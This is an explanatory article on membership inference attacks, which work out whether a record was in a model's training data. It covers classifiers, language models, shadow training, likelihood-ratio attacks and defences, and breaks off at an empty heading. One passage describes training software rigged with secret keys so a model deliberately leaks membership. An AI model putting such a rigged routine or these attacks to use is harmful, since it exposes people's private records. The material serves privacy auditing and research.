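# Membership inference without confidence scores: from classifiers to generative models

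## What membership inference asks and how its success is measured

Membership inference means working out from a trained machine-learning model's behaviour whether its training data contained a particular record, such as a hospital file, a photograph, a newspaper article or an exam question. Researchers call the model the target model, a record from its training data a member, and any other record a non-member.

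*Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) traces membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues used published statistics about a collection of genomes to infer that a particular genome was in it. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues built the first such attack on machine-learning models. They attacked classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, and used the probabilities that a classifier gives for those classes as evidence. Models that write text often expose no probabilities, so their testers need other evidence.

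Privacy auditors run membership tests to find out how much a model leaks about its training data. An attacker may want to learn membership itself. If a developer trained a model on the records of patients with one disease, anyone whose record is in the training data very probably has the disease. Hu and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats such a disclosure as a confidentiality violation. Data owners want to know whether a developer trained on their work. *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*, an article by the research group at the software company JetBrains, points to one such audit, which looked for a company's copyrighted books in OpenAI's training data. Benchmark organisers want to know whether a model trained on the test questions, because a good score would then mean little.

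### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the question into an experiment with a coin flip. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe it as a game between a challenger and a tester:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it.
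2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set; on tails, a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the record to the tester and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The tester queries the model and answers "member" or "non-member".

The records in the training data and those outside it come from the same population, so a record's topic, date or style doesn't reveal whether the model was trained on it. A tester who doesn't use the model will be right about half the time, and any accuracy above that must come from the model.

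Strictly, the game requires a newly trained model for every round. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, note that auditors commonly play many rounds at once by adding a random subset of many test records to each training run. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, took a similar approach with OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose maker, the Allen Institute for AI, has released its training data and recipe. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose one document from each pair. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the result with the institute's own run of that stage, which used the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

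For text, a yes-or-no answer is a simplification. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined the Pile, a large public training corpus, and found that its held-out Wikipedia texts share on average 32.5% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. Such a text counts as a non-member in the game, even though the model has trained on many of its phrases.

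### What each kind of model returns

A classifier takes one input and returns one probability per class, and these add up to 1. A classifier of animal photographs might return 0.92 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for horse. The usual measure of its error on a photograph, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the animal is a cat, the loss is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. Training lowers this loss on the training records, so a record with a low loss is more likely to be a member. The simplest attack, from Yeom and colleagues, labels a record a member if its loss is below a threshold. Shokri and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure, in which they train imitations of the target, called shadow models, to learn what probabilities a model tends to return for members.

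A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into a list of probabilities. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new list for the next position. Generating a page takes hundreds of these lists, and none of them contains the probability of the whole page.

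The chain rule of probability supplies that figure. To score an existing text, a tester feeds it to the model, ignores what the model would have written, and reads off at each position the probability of the token that actually comes next. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, write the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens as

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

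where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before $x_i$. Products of many small numbers shrink quickly. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.2 each give about $10^{-699}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Practitioners therefore add logarithms, and they divide by the number of tokens so that they can compare long texts with short ones. The result is the average log-likelihood:

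$$LL(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

The text "Good morning everyone" has three tokens if each word counts as one. Suppose the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "morning" 0.5 after "Good", and "everyone" 0.2 after "Good morning". The probability of the text is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −2.303, −0.693 and −1.609, and their average is −1.535. The loss is the negative of this average, 1.535. The perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 4.64, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.64 equally likely tokens.

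If the training data had contained this greeting many times, "everyone" might get 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the average log-likelihood would rise to −1.304. A tester looks for this kind of rise, but real ones tend to be much smaller. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a document that the model trained on once gained on average 0.0221 more per token than its held-out partner, about a tenth of the rise in the example.

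### From scores to success rates

Most methods give each record a membership score, such as its average log-likelihood, and call the record a member if the score exceeds a threshold. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of members that the tester flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the tester flags. Yeom and colleagues summarise a tester's performance as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which they call the membership advantage.

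Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the first against the second for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Carlini and colleagues object that averaging over all records hides what matters in a privacy test. To illustrate their argument with round numbers, suppose half of 10,000 records are members. Tester A knows that 100 particular records are members and tosses a coin for the other 9,900, which gives 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 right answers on average. Tester B has a faint hunch about every record and is right 50.5% of the time, which also gives 5,050. The two testers have the same accuracy and the same membership advantage, 0.01. But Tester A can name 100 members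 without error. If Tester B is equally reliable on members and non-members, B's list of suspected members contains 2,525 members and 2,475 non-members, with no way to tell them apart.

The AUC is also a poor measure of Tester A's success. Tester A ranks the 100 members it is certain about, 2% of the 5,000, above everything else and ranks the other members at random, so its AUC is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Tester A identifies 2% of members with no false positives, while random guessing identifies 1% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

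Real attacks have the same problem as the invented testers. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ran the loss attack on it. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack could therefore rule out membership for some images but establish it for practically none. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 0% of members.

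Banaei and colleagues found a similar gap on text. They compared the model with the institute's own run, a better comparison than any outsider could make, and obtained an AUC of 0.767 for documents the model had trained on once. With one threshold for all sources, the same score identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Training on a document once usually raises its score slightly, but by less than scores vary between documents, so no group of members scores clearly above the rest. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the detection rate to 16.5%, mostly because of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

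Small shifts in score add up across a whole collection. When Banaei and colleagues compared the mean score of 20 members with that of 20 non-members from matched sources, the AUC rose to 0.990. A publisher with a large catalogue may therefore get an answer when someone who wrote a single article would not. For a single article, the relevant figures are the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate and the proportion of members among the records tested.

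### What the tester can obtain

A tester with the model's weights can compute anything the model computes, including every token probability. A tester with probability access lacks the weights but can obtain the probability of each token in a chosen text. A tester with text-only access can send a prompt and see only the text the model generates.

Papers use different labels for these levels of access. Hu and colleagues use "black-box" for a tester who receives a classifier's probabilities. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* and *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) call access to token probabilities "grey-box" and reserve "black-box" for access to text alone. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) splits black-box access into "score-based" and "label-only", and notes that even score-based access exceeds what many commercial services provide.

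*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities on request. Those endpoints gave only the 5 to 20 most probable candidates at each position, and only for text the model was generating. Computing the average log-likelihood requires the probability of every token in a text the tester chooses. If one of those tokens is not among the top 20, the tester learns only an upper limit for its probability.

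Several newer commercial models reveal even less. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says to expect the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from the GPT-5 series. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user on Google's forum reports getting no logprobs from those two models, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A tester who can run a model with public weights can get its logprobs directly.

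### One pass over a huge corpus, or several over a small one

How much evidence of membership there is to detect depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Pre-training builds a language model from scratch on an enormous corpus, usually in about one epoch (one full pass over the data). OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens this way before the stage that Banaei and colleagues re-ran. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset, often for several epochs.

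Attacks on pre-trained models perform poorly. Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and no AUC exceeded 0.6 outside the GitHub portion of the data. Those attacks might have been too weak, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pre-trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known attacks, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The best AUC was 0.699 against models trained for one epoch on the recommended amount of data for their size.

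Membership is easier to detect when a model has trained on the same text more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for one pass over a full dataset, then trained the same architecture for two passes over half of it, which kept the total amount of training text the same. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Banaei and colleagues varied the number of copies of arXiv papers in the training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection rose from 6% of members with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The upper figures are rough because, with about 100 non-members per group, one or two documents determine the threshold.

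However, the stage of training is only a rough guide to the risk. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2's pre-training, mid-training and post-training data, and the best average AUC was 0.68. Detection was most successful on the mid-training data. They attribute this to the kind of data used in that stage, since curated mathematics problems were far easier to detect than anything else.

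Fine-tuned models can leak much more. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, for three epochs on Wikipedia text. They then used token probabilities from the fine-tuned model and the original GPT-2 to distinguish 10,000 training sequences from 10,000 unseen ones. They reached an AUC of 0.98 and identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The leakage depends heavily on how many weights fine-tuning can change. On a set of news articles, updating all of GPT-2's weights exposed 82.6% of members at the same false-positive rate. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, exposed 1.5%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing.

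## How the original attack reads membership from a classifier's confidence

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, attacked classifiers whose inner workings they could not see. Google and Amazon offered machine learning as a service at the time. A customer uploaded labelled records, and the company trained a classifier on them. The customer could then send the classifier new records and receive a confidence vector for each, which lists the probability of each class. Google did not tell customers what type of model it used or how it trained the model.

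Classifiers tend to be more confident on their training records than on other records, but the difference varies between models and classes, so a tester can't assume that a probability of 0.95 means "member". Shokri and colleagues therefore used shadow models, whose training records they had chosen themselves, to learn how to recognize members.

Their main dataset came from shopping histories. Each of its 197,324 records shows which of 600 products one customer bought. The researchers grouped the records into up to 100 "purchase styles", and the classifier predicted a customer's style. They used Google's service to train the target model on 10,000 of the records.

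### Shadow training

The attack has five steps:

1. The tester collects records that resemble the target's training data.
2. The tester trains several shadow models on different samples of these records, using the same service or algorithm that produced the target.
3. The tester sends each shadow model its own training records and an equal number of records it has not trained on. The confidence vectors for the training records get the label "in" and the others get the label "out".
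4. The tester sorts the labelled vectors by the true class of the record and trains a separate attack model for each class. An attack model is a small classifier that reads a confidence vector and answers "in" or "out".
5. The tester sends the record in question to the target once and passes the resulting vector to the attack model for the record's true class.

For the purchase data, Shokri and colleagues trained 20 shadow models on 10,000 records each. With 10,000 unseen records per model, this gave them 400,000 labelled vectors, or about 4,000 for each of the 100 attack models.

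The original attack used a separate attack model for each class because the typical confidence vector differs between classes. For example, a classifier might give an unmistakable purchase style a probability of 0.95 even for customers outside its training data, but give an ambiguous style 0.95 only when it has trained on the customer's record. A probability of 0.95 would then be strong evidence of membership only for the ambiguous style.

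### Real, noisy and synthetic shadow data

The tester needs shadow data but may have no real records, so Shokri and colleagues tried several substitutes. They measured precision (the share of records flagged as members that actually are members) and recall (the true-positive rate). Half the test records were members, so guessing gives a precision of 0.5.

With real purchase records that did not overlap with the target's training data, precision was 0.935 and recall 0.994. A second test used invented customers, for whom each of the 600 products was decided independently, at the rate at which real customers bought it. Their combinations of products were not realistic, but precision was still 0.795 and recall 0.991.

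A tester without even those statistics can use the target to generate data. The tester starts with a random list of purchases and queries the target for the probability of a chosen style. The tester then flips 128 randomly chosen entries, keeps the new list if the probability has not fallen, and repeats, flipping fewer entries after a run of failures. Once the chosen style is the target's top prediction, with a probability above 0.2, the list becomes a candidate for the shadow data. Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records in the experiment took about 4.7 million. Precision was 0.896, but recall fell to 0.526. For a few styles with very little training data, precision was below 0.1 because the search could not find typical customers. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may also fail for complex inputs such as high-resolution photographs.

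The attack worked nearly as well with noisy shadow data as with clean data. On a dataset of places that people in Bangkok had visited, its precision was 0.678 with real data, 0.666 with 10% of the entries randomised, and 0.613 with 20% randomised.

### Results on models trained by Google

Shokri and colleagues ran the attack on nine classifiers from Google's service. The census task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the hospital task was to predict a patient's main procedure.

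| Data | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census records | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
| Bangkok locations | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| Purchases | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Purchases | 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Purchases | 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
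| Purchases | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |

The attack was almost always right about the customers it flagged in the 100-class purchase model, but it was no better than guessing on the two-class purchase model and the census data. Precision on the hospital data averaged 0.657 but varied widely between patients, and it was above 0.85 for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

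### Why some classifiers leak more than others

A model overfits when it does better on its training records than on new records from the same population. The gap between training and test accuracy is 0.015 for the two-class purchase model, which barely overfits, and 0.340 for the 100-class model. The 100-class model makes many mistakes on new customers and almost none on the customers it trained on, which gives the attack models an obvious difference to learn.

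The number of classes also matters. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a two-class output contains only one independent number, while a 100-class output contains 99. Shokri and colleagues also suggest that a model has to remember more about its training data to tell many classes apart. In the purchase results, the accuracy gap grows with the number of classes, so those results can't separate this effect from overfitting. Comparisons with other datasets help a little. The location model has 30 classes and almost the same gap as the 100-class purchase model, 0.327 against 0.340, but the attack's precision was only 0.678. The hospital model has 100 classes and a gap of 0.151, and it leaked more than the 10-class purchase model, which has a gap of 0.133. Both comparisons suggest that the number of classes matters, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

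Overfitting can't fully explain the attack's success, because the type of model matters too. One of Amazon's models for the 100-class purchase data had a training accuracy of 1.00 and a test accuracy of 0.504, so it overfitted more than Google's. Yet the attack's median precision across classes was lower on Amazon's model, at 0.84 compared with 0.94 on Google's.

The accuracy gap is also a crude measure of overfitting because it ignores how confident the model is. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to 99.94% accuracy on its training images and 93.63% on new ones, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the new images. Among CIFAR-10 models with identical accuracy gaps, Carlini and colleagues found one that was 100 times as vulnerable to membership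 inference as another.

Yeom and colleagues showed that a model with almost no overfitting can leak membership if its training software is designed to make it do so. For each training record, their software adds artificial records, using secret keys to compute their inputs and labels from the original. A tester who knows the keys computes the same artificial inputs for a candidate record and checks whether the model returns the matching labels. On MNIST, this gave a membership advantage of at least 0.9, although the larger models' accuracy on training and new images differed by less than 0.02. Because the leak was deliberate, the result is weak evidence about ordinary models, but it shows that a small accuracy gap does not prove privacy.

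### Hiding the probabilities

One defence is to return less of the confidence vector. Shokri and colleagues tested this on neural networks they trained themselves, and compared it with other defences, including L2 regularisation and raising the temperature. L2 regularisation reduces overfitting by penalising large weights during training, while a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

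| Defence | Purchases: test accuracy | Purchases: attack accuracy | Hospital: test accuracy | Hospital: attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Return the top three classes with probabilities | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Return the top class with its probability | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Round probabilities to one decimal place | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
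| Raise the temperature to 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Return only the top label | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| L2 regularisation (strength 0.001) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The attack works almost as well when the classifier returns only the highest of its 100 probabilities. If it returns only the predicted label, attack accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.66 on purchases and from 0.83 to 0.73 on hospital stays. Up to a point, regularisation both reduces the leak and improves the classifier. At ten times the strength shown, attack accuracy on purchases fell to 0.53, but the classifier's test accuracy fell to 0.63.

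The attack still works on labels alone because a label can be right or wrong. Consider the simplest possible rule, which calls a record a member if the target classifies it correctly. The rule flags a member whenever the target is right about a training record, so its true-positive rate is the training accuracy. It flags a non-member whenever the target is right about a new record, so its false-positive rate is the test accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on members and non-members:

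$$\frac{\text{training accuracy}+(1-\text{test accuracy})}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

Yeom and colleagues prove a more general result for any loss that can't exceed some limit $B$. If a tester answers "non-member" with probability equal to a record's loss divided by $B$, the membership advantage is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, all divided by $B$. When the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, this procedure is the correctness rule, and its advantage is the accuracy gap.

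The correctness rule explains the 0.66 on purchases almost exactly. Shokri and colleagues do not report the network's training accuracy, but their label-only attack flagged 99% of members. If the attack followed the rule, training accuracy was also 0.99, and the formula gives 1/2 + (0.99 − 0.66)/2 = 0.665. Precision would be 0.99/(0.99 + 0.66) = 0.60, which matches the value they report.

On the hospital data, the attack used more than the correctness of the model's predictions. Given its recall of 0.93 and precision of 0.67, it must have flagged about 46% of non-members, while the correctness rule would have flagged 55%. Shokri and colleagues explain that a model tends to assign members and non-members to different wrong classes, and an attack model can learn these patterns. Later label-only attacks also alter the input slightly and check whether the label changes.

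Comparing the attack with the correctness rule also shows how much the probabilities contributed to its results on Google's models. On a balanced test, the rule's precision is the training accuracy divided by the sum of the training and test accuracies. For purchases with two classes, the rule's precision is 0.504 and the attack's is 0.505. With ten classes, they are 0.536 and 0.550. On these models, shadow training was barely more precise than checking whether the predicted label was right. With 100 classes, the rule's precision is 0.603 and the attack's is 0.935, so most of the evidence was in the probabilities.

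### One threshold on the loss

Yeom and colleagues' loss attack needs only one query to the target and uses the target's average training loss as its threshold. Developers often publish that average, so the tester can run the attack without collecting shadow data or training any models.

They compared precision with the figures that Shokri and colleagues had reported for similar networks. On MNIST, the loss threshold reached 0.505 and shadow training 0.517. On CIFAR-10, the threshold reached 0.694 and shadow training between 0.72 and 0.74. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, the threshold reached 0.874 and shadow training more than 0.99. Recall was above 0.99 for both attacks. The loss alone was therefore nearly as informative as the whole confidence vector when there were ten classes, but noticeably less so when there were 100.

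The threshold attack uses only the most important probability in the confidence vector, and it carries over to other kinds of model more directly than other versions of the attack. But it applies the same threshold to every record, so a non-member that is easy to classify can look just like a member.

### False alarms on good classifiers

Many of the classifiers in these early experiments were inaccurate. The CIFAR-100 network that Shokri and colleagues attacked classified only 20% of new images correctly. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) argued that confidence attacks fail on better classifiers and that the usual way of reporting results hides this failure.

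In one test on a CIFAR-100 network with a training accuracy of 95.8% and a test accuracy of 74.1%, the attack had a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 87.9%, but it also flagged 64.5% of non-members. Precision was high only because the evaluation set contained five members for every non-member, so calling every image a member would have given 83.3%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's precision fell to 57.7%, and with five non-members for every member it fell to 21.4%. The last figure is closer to what a tester should expect, because non-members far outnumber members in most real uses.

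Most of the false alarms came from images that the network classified correctly. The network gave the correct class an average probability of 94.2% when these images came from the training data and 90.9% when they were new. On these images, the attack was right 54% of the time and wrongly flagged 83.7% of non-members as members. Better attack models are unlikely to help, because Rezaei and Liu had already given theirs full access to the network and the true membership of up to 80% of the images.

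Their attacks sometimes did worse than the correctness rule. On Inception V3, a classifier for the large photo collection ImageNet, the trained attack had a balanced accuracy of 50.0% and the rule 54.1%. However, some of their figures for the rule on CIFAR-100 are hard to interpret. For one network they give 72.0%, although its training and test accuracies of 99.98% and 82.83% imply 58.6%.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) give a clear example of the problem in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. They examined a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classified all its training images and 95% of new ones. About 23% of the training images had a loss of zero, and so did about 23% of the test images. Loss can't be lower than zero, so a threshold that flags even one member also flags every non-member with zero loss.

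### Comparing a record with models that trained with and without it

A photograph can have a low loss because the model trained on it or because it is easy to classify. To tell which, the tester needs to know what its loss would have been if the model had not trained on it. Early attacks used one threshold for all records, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that adjusting the threshold for each record makes the attacks much stronger.

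Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, makes this adjustment with shadow models. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a separate statistical test for each record, with "the record was not in the training data" as the hypothesis to reject. For a record whose correct class is known, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without it.
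2. Ask each shadow model for the probability $p$ of the record's correct class, and convert it to $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the models that trained on the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$. Fit another to the values from the models that did not, with mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$.
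4. Query the target, convert its probability to $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ in the same way, and compute

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_{\text{obs}};\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the height of the normal curve at the observed value. A ratio above 1 means that the target behaves more like a model that trained on the record than one that did not. Step 2 converts the probabilities because raw values crowd together near 0 and 1, where a normal curve fits badly. The tester uses the likelihood ratio because Neyman and Pearson proved that a threshold on it detects the most members for any given false-positive rate. This guarantee is only approximate here because the tester sees one number per model and has to estimate the curves.

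Suppose a target gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for an ordinary photograph of a cat and 0.95 for a strange one. The loss threshold ranks the ordinary photograph as the likelier member. But suppose shadow models typically give the ordinary photograph 0.995 if they trained on it and 0.99 if they did not, while the figures for the strange photograph are 0.95 and 0.20. If all the normal curves have a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is 0.78 for the ordinary photograph and about 12,000 for the strange one. The strange photograph's ratio is so much higher because a model that had not trained on it would be very unlikely to give it 0.95, whereas models typically give the ordinary photograph 0.99 even without training on it.

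Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks on the same classifiers, using 256 shadow models. The detection rates below are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: detection rate | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shadow training (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
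| Likelihood ratio | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

The likelihood-ratio attack is only slightly better on average than the older attacks, but when few false alarms are allowed, it still finds members while the older attacks find almost none. Much of the gain depends on treating each record separately. On CIFAR-10, a single loss threshold for all images detected only 0.1% of members, even with the conversion to $\phi$ and several queries per image. Setting a separate threshold for each image raised the loss attack's detection rate from 0% to 1.7%. Adding the conversion and the normal curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

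This answers part of Rezaei and Liu's criticism, because comparing each record with its own baseline identifies the members that are highly exposed. Rezaei and Liu were still right that members and non-members look alike when a model classifies both correctly, and the new attack misses more than nine in ten CIFAR-10 members at this false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues found that unusual records are the easiest to detect. When they added deliberately mislabelled images to the training data, the shadow models trained with and without those images differed far more than they did for ordinary images.

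The attack takes a lot of computation because the tester has to train new models after learning which record to test. An "offline" version reduces this computation by using only models that did not train on the record. It estimates how often such a model would be as confident as the target. This version detected 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members, compared with 8.4% for the full attack. The shadow models don't have to match the target exactly. Using a different architecture for them reduced detection on one network from 5% to 4%, and shadow data that did not overlap with the target's training data worked as well as data that did. Carlini and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model, using the model's loss on each text.

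### How reliable the calibrated attack is

Jebreel and colleagues tested the likelihood-ratio attack on classifiers trained as a careful developer might train them. To reduce overfitting, they used three standard methods, altering the training images at random, switching off random parts of the network during training and penalising large weights. On CIFAR-10, the attack's detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced it further, to 0.5%. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the three methods, and to 97.0% with the ImageNet network.

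They also trained a basic model on the 100-class purchase data, using about half of all the records instead of 10,000. It reached a test accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 65.9% for Google's model. The likelihood-ratio attack detected 4.5% of the basic model's members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and 0.8% when they trained with measures against overfitting. So the original experiment's precision of 0.935 applies to a badly overfitted model, not to shopping records in general.

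Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Researchers usually set it with the target's own members and non-members, which a real tester can't identify. Jebreel and colleagues instead set it with the shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On the CIFAR-10 models with reduced overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. If 10% of the candidate records were members, 91% of the flagged records would be members on average. If only 1% were, the average would be 67%.

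## Why a single confidence value fails for generated text

The attacks in the previous section start from the probabilities that a classifier returns for a record. The nearest equivalent for a text generator is the probability it assigned to the text it just wrote. That value is weak evidence of membership for five reasons. A generator has too many possible outputs to list. The value measures how likely the generator's own wording was, not the record's. Differences in length and predictability between texts are far larger than differences in how training affected them. Developers train on most texts only once or a few times. Many commercial services return no probabilities at all.

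### Too many possible outputs to list

A classifier with 100 classes can return 100 probabilities. For a text generator, every text it could write is a class of its own. Tang, Lueck and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested membership inference on models that summarise documents. One of these models, BART, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, and its summaries of chat conversations could run to 60 tokens. The number of different 60-token sequences is

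$$50{,}265^{60}\approx 1.2\times 10^{282}.$$

For the news summaries in the same study, which could run to 140 tokens, the number of possible sequences is about $10^{658}$. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but too many remain even without the gibberish. If only two tokens made sense at each of 60 positions, there would still be $2^{60}$ sensible summaries, or about a billion billion.

Hisamoto, Post and Duh (2019) make this point about machine translation in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They write that a translation service can return at most one score for the translation it chose. If a classifier gives one class a probability of 0.9, the other classes share the remaining 0.1. But a translation with a probability of one in a million may be far more probable than any alternative, or only slightly more probable than a thousand others, and the score alone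 doesn't distinguish the two cases.

However, a tester can do quite well without the full list. Shokri and colleagues' attack worked almost as well when the classifier returned only the top class and its probability. A tester with access to token probabilities can also use the chain rule to score any chosen text without scoring every alternative text. For a 60-token summary, the model computes 60 lists of next-token probabilities, about three million numbers, and the tester needs only one number from each list. The size of the output space rules out an exact copy of the original attack, but it doesn't by itself explain why a single value works so badly.

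### The score describes the model's own wording

In the classifier attack, the tester knows the record's true class and looks at the probability the model assigns to it. If the tester receives only the top class and its probability, that class is still nearly always the true one for a member, because an overfitted classifier classifies almost all its training records correctly.

Each record in a translation model's training data pairs a source sentence with a reference translation. But a sentence has many acceptable translations, so the model's output may differ from the reference even if the model trained on that pair. When it does, the confidence score for the output is for a text that isn't in the record.

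An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model trained on the German sentence "Der Hund schläft" with the reference translation "The dog is asleep". A model that did not train on the pair gives these probabilities:

- "The dog is sleeping": 0.60
- "The dog is asleep": 0.15
- all other translations together: 0.25

Training on the pair raises the probability of "The dog is asleep" from 0.15 to 0.25. The probabilities of the other translations fall in proportion, and "The dog is sleeping" drops to 0.53. If the service always returns the most probable translation, it returns "The dog is sleeping" both before and after training. The tester can't see the rise for "The dog is asleep", which is the evidence of membership. The score the tester can see falls, so the model appears less confident about the sentence after training on it than before.

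Real scores have also been disappointing. Hisamoto and colleagues describe the translation score as "far inferior" to a classifier's full distribution. Tang and colleagues use a confidence score as only one of five features, and the other four measure how closely the generated summary matches the reference.

The remedy is to score the record's own text, but few commercial interfaces offer this. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the technical reference for one of its main interfaces, describes a "logprobs" option that returns log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates. Asking the model to repeat the record doesn't solve the problem, because once the record is in the prompt, the model can copy it with near certainty whether or not it was in the training data.

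A tester could instead submit the first few words of the record, look up the true next token among the candidates the interface returns, add that token to the prompt and repeat. A 200-token text would take about 200 requests. The interface returns at most 20 candidates per position, so surprising tokens, such as those in an unusual name, would often be missing. A chat model may also respond to the fragment rather than continue it, and the probabilities would then be for the start of its reply.

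### Length and predictability outweigh membership

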